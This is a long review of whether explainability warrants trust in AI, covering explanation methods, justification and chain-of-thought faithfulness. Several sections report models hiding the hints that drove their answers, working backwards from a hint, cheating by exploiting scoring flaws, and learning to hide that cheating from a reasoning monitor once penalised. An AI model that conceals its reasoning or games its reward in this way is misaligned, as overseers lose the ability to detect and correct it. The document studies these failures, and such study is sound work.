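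trustworthiness = P(the system succeeds on the contract | B)

B stands for all the available evidence about the system's behaviour, including test results and mathematical proofs. Shen calls this evidence *behaviour certificates*. Knowing how a system works matters only if it helps predict what the system will do.

Shen argues that users who have plenty of data from the conditions in which they will use a system can run it on that data and measure how often it succeeds. Otherwise, they have to infer its success from evidence about other conditions. Shen admits that interpretability can be useful here, because it may need less data and works better when nobody has fully specified the contract. Running a model at will is therefore sufficient for warranted trust only if the user knows which inputs to try and can recognise a bad output. The claim that it is necessary is also hard to reconcile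 with counting proofs as evidence, since a proof could show that a program will satisfy a contract before anyone has run it.

### When explanation fails between honest people

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that sometimes no explanation is available, and that people may then have to rely on trust instead. Their mathematical model shows how an explanation can fail even when both parties are honest, rational and motivated, and understand each other perfectly.

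The model represents each person's knowledge as a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. To convey a concept that the listener lacks, the explainer must find a concept they share and lead the listener from it, link by link, to the new one. Neither knows in advance which concepts they share, so the explainer has to try concepts one at a time.

Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to explain a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to a doctor. The engineer could compare it to seeking several second opinions, which the doctor would understand immediately. But the engineer may start with the mathematics instead and not think of the comparison before the consultation ends.

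In the simplest version of the model, every concept in the explainer's network links directly to every other. If the explainer has N concepts and shares K of them with the listener, the average number of attempts needed to find a shared one is:

average attempts = N / (K + 1)

If 9 of 1,000 concepts are shared, finding a shared one takes 100 attempts on average. With 99 shared, it takes 10. It is therefore much easier to explain things to people who already know a good deal about a subject than to people who know little.

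Each attempt takes time, and each failure gives the two reason to think they have less in common than they thought. Suppose they start by treating every amount of overlap as equally likely. The chance that the first attempt works is then 1/2. If it fails, the chance for the second is 1/3, then 1/4, and so on. If a successful explanation is worth 100 units to them and each attempt takes time worth 15, the sixth attempt has an expected value of about 14, so it is rational to stop after five failures. But they might have had plenty in common: if they shared 100 of 1,000 concepts, five failures in a row would still happen about 59% of the time, although continuing until an attempt worked would have taken about 10 attempts on average.

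Some of the model's assumptions make explanation look harder than it is. In practice, a good teacher can learn more from a failed attempt than just which concept is missing, and a single question may reveal that the listener knows a whole subject. Other assumptions make explanation look easier than it is, namely that the listener accepts any chain of links, however long, and that the explainer understands the thing to be explained. Often nobody understands an opaque network that well, so opacity adds to the difficulty the model describes. Even a completely transparent system might be impossible to explain to a particular patient in a ten-minute appointment.

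This counts against any view that each user must understand a system before trusting it, because few patients could then trust their surgeons. It does not show that trust is inevitable, though the paper's title suggests it may be. Someone who cannot follow an explanation can test the advice, ask a person who understands the explanation, or do without the advice. If they do trust the advice, the explanation's failure does not warrant that trust. They still need evidence that the advice is good, such as a track record.

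Truong and colleagues themselves call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because a person who takes advice on trust cannot adapt it to a new situation or teach it to others. They also warn that language models can produce convincing but spurious explanations, which may win people's trust now and make them less likely to ask for real explanations later.

### Whether a record supports predictions in new conditions

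Much of this disagreement is about how far a good record justifies trust in new kinds of cases. Suppose the owner of Baron's alien device develops a nut allergy. The device has an excellent record of suggesting meals that the owner enjoys, but the record contains no case in which an enjoyable meal would have been dangerous. If the owner knew whether the device's suggestions depend on health or only on taste, they could predict whether it would still suggest meals with nuts. Otherwise, they have to find out by trying its suggestions.

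Duede (2022) argues that past reliability, whether of a particular system or of deep learning generally, cannot by itself justify scientists in relying on deep learning models. Duede calls such evidence "brute inductive considerations". Buijsman describes a case that shows the danger. Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. The error was easy to understand afterwards, since both are round and orange. But engineers generally discover such mistakes only through extensive testing, because they do not understand the systems well enough to anticipate them.

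Knowing how something works does not guarantee safety either. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists discovered, in 1971, how it relieves pain. About a decade later, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Neither the long record of safe use nor knowledge of the mechanism had revealed the danger. Researchers found it by comparing children who fell ill with children who did not.

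Anyone who predicts from a record assumes that new cases will resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. The alien device seems safe to depend on partly because people already know that their tastes change slowly and that a bad recipe does little harm. Baron's example therefore relies on both a record and ordinary knowledge about food, which helps the owner judge which changes to worry about. The owner can gain such knowledge without looking inside the system, by changing one thing at a time, such as the ingredients on hand or the number of guests, and seeing what happens to the recipes.

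Warranted trust therefore does not strictly require explainability where people can test a system in the conditions in which they will use it and recognise its mistakes. Explainability becomes more valuable the more those conditions differ from the ones tested. It is most valuable for a system that might, like the agents discussed earlier, behave well only when someone is checking. However, the explanations that people can actually get may not be accurate enough to help.

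### Whether people are owed reasons

Suppose the alien device predicts which prisoners will reoffend, and has never been wrong. A parole board refuses to release a prisoner because the device predicts that she will reoffend. She asks why, and the board replies that the device is always right. She may well believe this, and her trust in its accuracy may be warranted, but she still doesn't know what counted against her.

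Buijsman collects several arguments that this is unjust. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to *informed self-advocacy*, so they need to know the rules in order to plan and the reasons for a decision in order to challenge it. The prisoner can't plan or challenge the decision in this way. Vaassen bases a similar argument on people's ability to shape their own lives, and Chan argues that doctors who respect their patients must be able to explain their recommendations. Seth Lazar argues that whoever uses AI to exercise power over people needs legitimate authority as well as good results, and that in a democracy this includes being able to explain decisions.

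These are strong reasons to give explanations, but they do not show that trust requires them. A trustworthy device could still wrong the prisoner by leaving her without an answer, and a full explanation might reveal that the device was not trustworthy. Explanation bears on trust when giving reasons is part of what people trust an institution to do. If a bank has promised to judge applicants only on relevant grounds, its customers cannot tell from repayment rates alone whether it keeps that promise. Cheon (2025) makes this connection, arguing that explicability serves the warranted trust of those who receive decisions as well as the autonomy of those who make them.

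Reasons can also improve results. A decision may be wrong because of false data, missing information or bad reasoning. People can correct the data if they know what it was, but they cannot challenge reasoning that nobody can state. A more accurate system also does not always lead people to make better decisions. In a study by Dell'Acqua that Buijsman describes, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Those whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, the argument from results favours using it.

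One proposal is to publish a system's aims, error rates and known biases without explaining its outputs. This gives people grounds to object to the system as a whole, but a loan applicant who thinks the bank misjudged her learns nothing about her own case. *Justifiability and AI* suggests justifying decisions instead of explaining them. It distinguishes *motivating* reasons, which led to a decision, from *normative* reasons, which count in its favour. For instance, a bank might justify refusing a loan by citing the applicant's heavy debts, even if its system based the decision on something else. She could then dispute the debts. But if the system was using her postcode as a stand-in for her race, she would not learn this from the justification, even if it was sound.

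Buijsman proposes making the decision explainable while leaving the system opaque. At one health insurer, an AI system scores each claim, and the company pays the high-scoring ones automatically. An employee examines the rest without advice from the system and pays many of them too. Anyone whose claim fails can therefore get reasons from the person who rejected it. In another case, a system suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors then make a diagnosis that they can explain entirely from the test results.

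This arrangement gives people reasons for the decisions they are most likely to contest. But the opaque system still determines whose claims go to the slower human review and which tests the doctors consider. A group of customers whose claims always went to review might fairly ask why, and the employees could not tell them.

Baron, who denies that trust in AI needs explanations, also sees a possible moral case for them. People already put up with governments and companies whose decisions they cannot follow, and Baron thinks this gets them into trouble. A society might be morally healthier if it refused to depend on complex systems it did not understand, even if that made it less efficient. Baron regards this as partly a political question about what relationship people want with their institutions.

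## What an explanation shows about whether the system is right

Even someone who has no right to an explanation may want one as evidence of whether a particular answer is correct. This evidence is weaker the more often the system gives equally convincing explanations for wrong answers.

Suppose a diagnostic system is right in 80% of cases, and a doctor finds 90% of its explanations convincing both when it is right and when it is wrong. Out of 1,000 diagnoses, 800 are right, and 720 of these come with a convincing explanation, as do 180 of the 200 wrong ones. Of the 900 diagnoses with convincing explanations, 720 are right. This is 80%, the same as for all diagnoses, so finding an explanation convincing does not help her judge whether the diagnosis is right.

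Now suppose that she finds the explanations convincing in only 30% of the wrong cases. Then 60 wrong diagnoses convince her, along with the 720 right ones, and a diagnosis with a convincing explanation is right about 92% of the time. Unconvincing explanations are informative too. They come with 80 right diagnoses and 140 wrong ones, so a diagnosis with an unconvincing explanation is right only about 36% of the time. The general rule is:

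odds after a convincing explanation = odds before × (share of right answers that convince ÷ share of wrong answers that convince)

The odds that the diagnosis is right start at 4 to 1. In the first case the ratio in brackets is 1, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. In the second case the ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 12 to 1. Making the explanations clearer or more fluent does not help if it raises both shares in the same proportion.

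An explanation can be true and still come with a wrong answer. *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt's student commentary on medical AI, describes a case in which IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The system cited a study showing that the drug works, but the drug is used only when the cancer has spread there. Doctors could easily spot this mistake, but they might miss a subtler one with an equally respectable citation.

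### A model no better than chance

Explanations are most useful when they show where a system goes wrong. Jacovi and colleagues give the example, mentioned earlier, of a model that is no better than chance overall. Suppose it predicts whether loan applicants will repay, and is right about 45 of 50 salaried applicants but only 5 of 50 self-employed ones, or 50 of 100 overall. A loan officer who learns this pattern from an explanation can follow the model for salaried applicants and do the opposite of what it recommends for self-employed ones, and she will be right about 90 of the 100.

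The model itself has not improved. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its overall accuracy than on knowing what distinguishes the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

The loan officer could have found the same pattern without an explanation by counting each group's errors separately. But applicants can be grouped in many ways, and an explanation can suggest which groups to compare. Reversing the model's answers works only because there are two possible answers. If there were ten, she would know that the model was usually wrong about self-employed applicants but not what the right answer was. The benefit also depends on whether the explanation is faithful, because if it named the wrong feature, such as age instead of employment, she would reverse many correct answers.

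### How post hoc explanations mislead

LIME fits its simple formula to the model's behavior rather than to the facts, so the formula can match a wrong decision as closely as a right one. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the decision is right. The explanation's content may be evidence of whether the decision is right, but only for someone who knows which factors ought to matter.

LIME's formula can also misrepresent the model. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, illustrate this with an imaginary law school that admits applicants based on their college grade average and their score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They invented records for 150 students and fitted two models to them. The first adds up the two numbers with fixed weights, so its boundary between admission and rejection is a straight line, and it misclassifies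 nine students. The second, a small neural network with a curved boundary, misclassifies six.

The school explains the network's decisions with a straight line that closely follows the curve for applicants with LSAT scores of about 165. For applicants who score 175, the line implies that a grade average of 3.0 is enough, but the network requires 3.4. An applicant with that score who trusted the line and reapplied with an average of 3.2 would be rejected again.

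In practice, LIME draws a new line for each applicant, and the line for someone with a score of 175 would fit the curve better near that score. Babic and Cohen think this makes the problem worse, because two applicants can receive different accounts of the same admissions rule. They compare it to someone who rejects a man for being under six feet tall and a month later is seriously dating a man who is 5 feet 8 inches. They call such explanations "insincere-by-design". The "bait and switch" is that the methods are presented as giving the actual reasons for a decision but give only a story consistent with it.

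This is somewhat unfair to local explanations. A curve has different slopes in different places, and a line that fits well near an applicant's position can tell her whether a few more points would have got her in. But she cannot use it to plan a large change, or to find out whether the school applied the same rule to everyone. Babic and Cohen would rather institutions chose openly between a simple model and a slightly more accurate one that nobody can read. In their example, the simple model makes three extra mistakes in 150.

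Explanation methods can also disagree about a single decision. The credit model used earlier to illustrate SHAP gave an applicant 50 points with no information, 70 with only the income, 40 with only the debts and 55 with both. There are at least three reasonable ways to score what each fact contributed:

| Way of scoring | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Add each fact on its own | +20 | −10 |
| Average over both orders, as SHAP does | +17.5 | −12.5 |
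| Remove each fact from the full application | +15 | −15 |

Income mattered more than debts according to the first two methods, while the third gave them equal weight. All three results are correct, because each method measures something slightly different about the model. But an applicant who receives only one pair of numbers would probably not realise that another method would have given a different pair.

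Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that when explanation methods disagree, there is usually no known correct explanation to check them against. They propose trusting an explanation more if several methods produce it. This test is sensible if the methods tend to make different mistakes. But LIME and SHAP both describe a decision as a sum of separate feature contributions, so both could miss the same interaction between features.

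Schuster and Boge accept that all the methods may agree and still be wrong, so they also require each method to give consistent explanations for relevantly similar cases. Hackstadt notes that some heatmaps of medical images change when someone alters the image imperceptibly, and these would fail the test. But passing the test does not show that a method's explanations are right, since a method that always highlighted the middle of the picture would be consistent too.

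Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, is more pessimistic. He compares a post hoc explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read, so nobody can judge its quality. When a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can check the result without any explanation. But no test can confirm that someone is a good candidate for a job, so people need to know what the system considered, and they cannot learn this from an explanation whose quality is unknown. Robbins sees a use for explanations in research. If a method highlights an unexpected feature of cancerous moles, scientists can investigate whether it is a sign of cancer, and the discovery would be valuable even if the explanation was not quite faithful to the system.

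People can test an explanation by what it predicts, so the comparison with translation goes too far. If a bank says its system refused a loan because of the applicant's debts, the bank can rerun the application with lower debts. If the system still refuses, something is wrong with the explanation. If it approves the loan, the debts made a difference, although other things may have too.

### Good reasons instead of causes

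In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and the ethicist Julian Savulescu make the proposal mentioned earlier to justify decisions instead of explaining them. They model this on American appeals courts, which normally consider whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and do not try to discover what really moved the judge. They conclude that people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

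Their main example is a queue of 100 patients who need kidneys. An algorithm gives the first 50 places to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the other 50 to black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. A black patient in 57th place would learn little that matters morally from a LIME formula. Someone who doesn't know how the algorithm produced this order can still see that it is very hard to defend, by considering how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long each patient would live.

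A justification, like an explanation, is evidence that a decision is right only if right decisions are easier to justify than wrong ones. People can often find good reasons for a decision that has already been made.

A sound justification can also hide what a system used, as when a bank's system used postcodes as a stand-in for race. The paper describes a hypothetical algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. If the algorithm were opaque, the hospital might still be able to give such a patient good medical reasons for their position. To discover the flaw, someone would have to find out what the algorithm used, or compare drivers of red sports cars with everyone else.

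### The written reasoning of language models

Researchers often treat a language model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as a direct account of how it reached that answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the written reasoning to show how the model worked. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

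Barez and colleagues set out four criteria for faithful reasoning. Each step must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning and not on something else, the reasoning must include every factor that was critical to the answer, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness is an odd criterion for faithfulness, because a model could accurately report bad reasoning, and they accept that it is not strictly required.

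Most of the evidence comes from experiments with hints. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by example questions whose right answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, they justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the position. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

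Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

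Five of the hints were in words, and they changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these, but the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not noticeably more faithful. The kind of hint also mattered:

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
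|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, rarely changed the models' answers.

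In the other 3,115 runs, the model switched to a wrong answer and its reasoning did not state why, so a person reading that reasoning would have had no warning of the hint. In a rough search for telltale words, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. People who see only a model's final answer can therefore miss signs of a hint that appear in its reasoning.

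These percentages depend heavily on the method, so none of them measures how faithful a model's reasoning is in general. When Young scored the same runs differently, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also reports a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

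Written reasoning can be unfaithful without any hint. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that made a mistake in their working and then silently corrected it. For example, a model might calculate the longest side of a right triangle as 16 but then use the correct length, 13, to work out the perimeter, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer. A mistake in the reasoning therefore does not always mean that the answer is wrong, and convincing reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer.

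Barez and colleagues suspect that models' explanations leave things out partly because a model may reach an answer by several routes at once, while its text can describe only one at a time. For instance, a model may recall that 12 × 12 is 144 and also calculate the square root of 144. If they are right, some omissions are unavoidable.

### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short account of a complicated process leaves things out, but what it includes may still be accurate.

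Researchers gave three small language models questions with hints. The usual test classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful because it did not mention the hint. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. This happened in more than 20% of cases for many combinations of model, question set and hint, with a maximum of 60%. In another test, they made a model forget individual steps of its reasoning. For one model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

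Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question 128 times and estimated how likely each model was to mention the hint at least once in several attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

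The results with three dots show that reasoning can affect the answer even if it leaves out the hint. The results with repeated attempts are less reassuring than they look, because a user normally reads only one attempt. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. An omission can also be harmful even when the reasoning contributed to the answer. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write down only the facts that support it. Those facts would help produce the answer, but the reader would not know that the selection was biased.

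How much a model relies on its written reasoning probably also depends on the difficulty of the question. It can often answer an easy question without the written steps, but may need them for a hard one. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests this by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and checking whether they affect what it writes next. It reports that task difficulty affects how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Faithfulness on easy multiple-choice questions may therefore be a poor guide to faithfulness on a long calculation.

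### Finding errors with unfaithful reasoning

A written argument can be evidence for an answer even if the model found the answer some other way. If a model recalls a theorem from its training data and then writes a valid proof, the theorem is true, and a mathematician can confirm this by checking the proof. Wrong answers seldom come with arguments that pass careful checking, so an argument that passes is strong evidence, much stronger than one that merely sounds plausible.

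Barez and colleagues discuss a medical version of this reply. A model might copy a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine. The textbook reasoning could help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it could also hide a systematic error, because the doctor would not learn that the model had copied it from another case.

A model's written reasoning can also help people catch misconduct. Baker and colleagues found that models trained on realistic tasks sometimes wrote openly about cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in how the task was scored. A monitor that reads the reasoning can catch this even if it omits much else. Complicated cheating may also require planning that a model cannot do without writing it down.

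Reasoning that mentions cheating is strong evidence of it, but reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is weaker evidence that there was none. Suppose that an agent cheats on 20% of its tasks, and that its reasoning mentions the cheating in 70% of those cases and never mentions cheating when the agent didn't cheat. If the reasoning for a task doesn't mention cheating, the chance that the agent cheated on it falls from 20% to about 7%. If the reasoning mentions only 25% of the cheating, the chance falls only to about 16%.

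Monitoring a model's reasoning becomes less informative if developers also use the results to train the model. When Baker and colleagues penalised models for reasoning that revealed cheating, the models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's written account with its internal activity. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the sum of a number near 36 and a number near 60, while other parts did more exact addition. When asked how it found the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that led to 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked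 backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would produce 4.

The text alone would not have revealed this. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions another study of internal activity, which found that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning as if still working it out. But such analysis takes a lot of computing power, is hard to apply to the largest models, and can be hard even for experts to interpret.

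It may also be less useful for explaining ordinary behaviour than these examples suggest. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what a model will do when someone changes the prompt. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it wrongly described randomNum(10, 2) as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The program called the function's two inputs "max" and "min", which misleadingly suggests a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts, which is good evidence that the names caused it.

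Karvonen and colleagues collected many experiments like this one. They gave a second AI system a model's answer and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it how likely the change was to affect the answer. In some trials, the second system could use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide some unusual behaviour. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever indicated that the first caused the second. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the answer.

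This result does not cover tools that alter a model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded them because using one would be close to running the experiment that the system was supposed to predict. Training models on the results of such experiments did help. The models became substantially better at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, even with kinds of prompt they had not been trained on.

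Anyone who can rerun a system can test the effect of a change directly instead of relying on a prediction. The hard part is knowing which of the many possible changes to try, and even an unreliable explanation can suggest one.

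## How explanations change people's trust and reliance in experiments

Most people who receive an explanation will read it and decide whether to accept the system's answer without ever rerunning the system to test it. Many experiments have measured how explanations affect people's reported trust in a system. Fewer have measured whether explanations lead people to follow the system when it is right and reject its advice when it is wrong.

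### Explanations and reported trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in trust that is associated with explainability, which is only about 4%. Atf and Lewis call the relationship "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but it is weak on the scale they use, which classes correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak.

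About 78% of the variation between the studies' results was also more than chance would produce, and Atf and Lewis's figures imply that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting. In one study they describe, residents of a district in Vienna helped design an app that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the app mostly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

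There are reasons to treat even the average with caution. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies that did not report statistics, but also that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews. It is unclear how those 30 yielded correlations. Their definition of trust also combines Dwyer's two categories, trust that companies win by persuasion and trust that people form for themselves from the facts.

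Even a strong correlation between explainability and trust would not show that the trust was warranted. Suppose an explanation method raises trust by one point in good and bad systems alike. Explainability and trust would be positively correlated, but users would be no better at telling the systems apart. Suppose another method raises trust by one point in good systems and lowers it by one point in bad ones. With equal numbers of each, average trust would not change and the correlation would be about zero, yet users need this second method because it helps them tell good systems from bad ones.

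To distinguish the two methods, researchers must vary the system's quality, as in the three-step test of warranted trust. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) did this in an online game about loan applications. Each participant received recommendations from two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other deliberately degraded to about 65%. Average trust on a five-point scale was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 among participants who saw which factors mattered most, 3.87 among those who got more context, and 4.22 among those who could question the system.

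But these averages combine the two systems, so they don't show whether explanations widened the gap between them. Sunny mentions that participants accepted the worse system more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning. If so, explanations increased trust in a system that deserved less of it. But with only 15 participants, about four for each kind of explanation, the study was far too small to settle this.

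Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, studied eight professionals doing their normal work of marking arousals (brief disturbances) in recordings of patients' sleep. An AI system suggested arousals, sometimes without explanation and sometimes with its confidence and the signals that had influenced it most. On a ten-point scale, the professionals' trust in the system averaged 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly higher than their confidence in their own unaided scoring (8.4).

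The professionals' results did not clearly justify that much trust. When Kraft and colleagues used the consensus of nine experts as the standard, the AI's help did not improve the professionals' overall accuracy. The professionals found more of the real arousals but also marked more false ones, and on average they could not tell the system's good suggestions from its bad ones. The AI did help when the standard was the clinic's own routine scoring, the kind of data the system was trained on.

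By that second standard, explanations helped professionals who scored a recording themselves and then used the AI to review their work. Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30%, but they measured performance relative to how well the AI did alone, and the AI did worse on the recordings that came with explanations. The professionals' own scores were about 13% higher with explanations (0.59 compared with 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1). Working with explanations also took about twice as long.

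One participant told the researchers that the system marked 95% of arousals correctly. This was true in the sense that the system found 73 of the 76 arousals in the experts' consensus, but it also marked 137 false ones, so only about a third of its marks were right. The participant accepted most of its suggestions and ended up with 236 false arousals, more than anyone else. Later, working without explanations, the same person looked only at the places the system had marked. Kraft and colleagues call this trust misplaced, although the participant's mistake was trusting the marks to be correct, not trusting the system to find the arousals.

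In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that SHAP, LIME and similar methods produce. Participants saw each chart once by itself and once with an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the written explanations raised participants' average sense of understanding the model behind the chart from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Trust tended to rise most among people whose sense of understanding rose most. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone actually understood the model better, and they measured trust with a single question.

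The models were identical with and without the text, so the extra trust was not a response to better models. It may also have had little to do with understanding. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the text, to mention any known improvements in accuracy. In its text about a system that inspects circuit boards, participants read that heatmaps like the one in front of them had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. That is a good reason to trust the heatmap more, but it describes past results rather than how the model works.

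Of these three experiments, only Sunny's deliberately varied the system's quality. The other two show that explanations can raise reported trust, but not whether trust would have fallen if the system had been worse.

### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Overreliance means following a system's output when it is wrong, and researchers usually measure it as the share of wrong answers that people accept. They also need to compare that share with the share of right answers people accept, because someone who rejects everything never over-relies.

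Early results were discouraging. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people food recommendations with real explanations, with explanations that contained no information, or with none. People trusted the system about as much with the empty explanations as with the real ones. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely and were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. In the same year, Bansal and colleagues studied teams in which the person and the AI system were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong, even when human experts had written the explanations.

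Language models give explanations by default, which makes it more important to know how explanations affect reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, participants saw an answer from Theta, a fictional language model that was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came with a paragraph of supporting details, three links to sources, both or neither.

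| What came with the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When a wrong answer came without sources, 65% would have asked a follow-up question if it had no explanation, but only 28% if it had one.

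Whether explanations or sources are better for accuracy depends on how often the system is right. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, people got about 53% of the questions right with sources alone and about 48% with explanations alone. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get 72% right with explanations and 69% with sources, but 90% if they accepted every answer. With a system that good, even an empty explanation would improve accuracy if it made people defer more, so an improvement in accuracy does not by itself show that explanations helped people judge the answers.

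Some people did notice what the explanations contained. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for example, gave the country's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. Contradictions made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but people still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones.

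Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found that people can rely on an explanation instead of checking the answer. Participants judged whether details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science news articles, such as where a study took place, were correct. About 30% were wrong. Some participants could consult the whole article, others saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the rest saw a language model's justification of the answer. Both the paragraphs and the justifications saved time. People who had the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those who had the whole article, but people who had the justifications missed more errors, even though the language model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong when asked to justify it.

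Reasoning models can also show users the long chain of reasoning that comes before an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who cannot solve a problem themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

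| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

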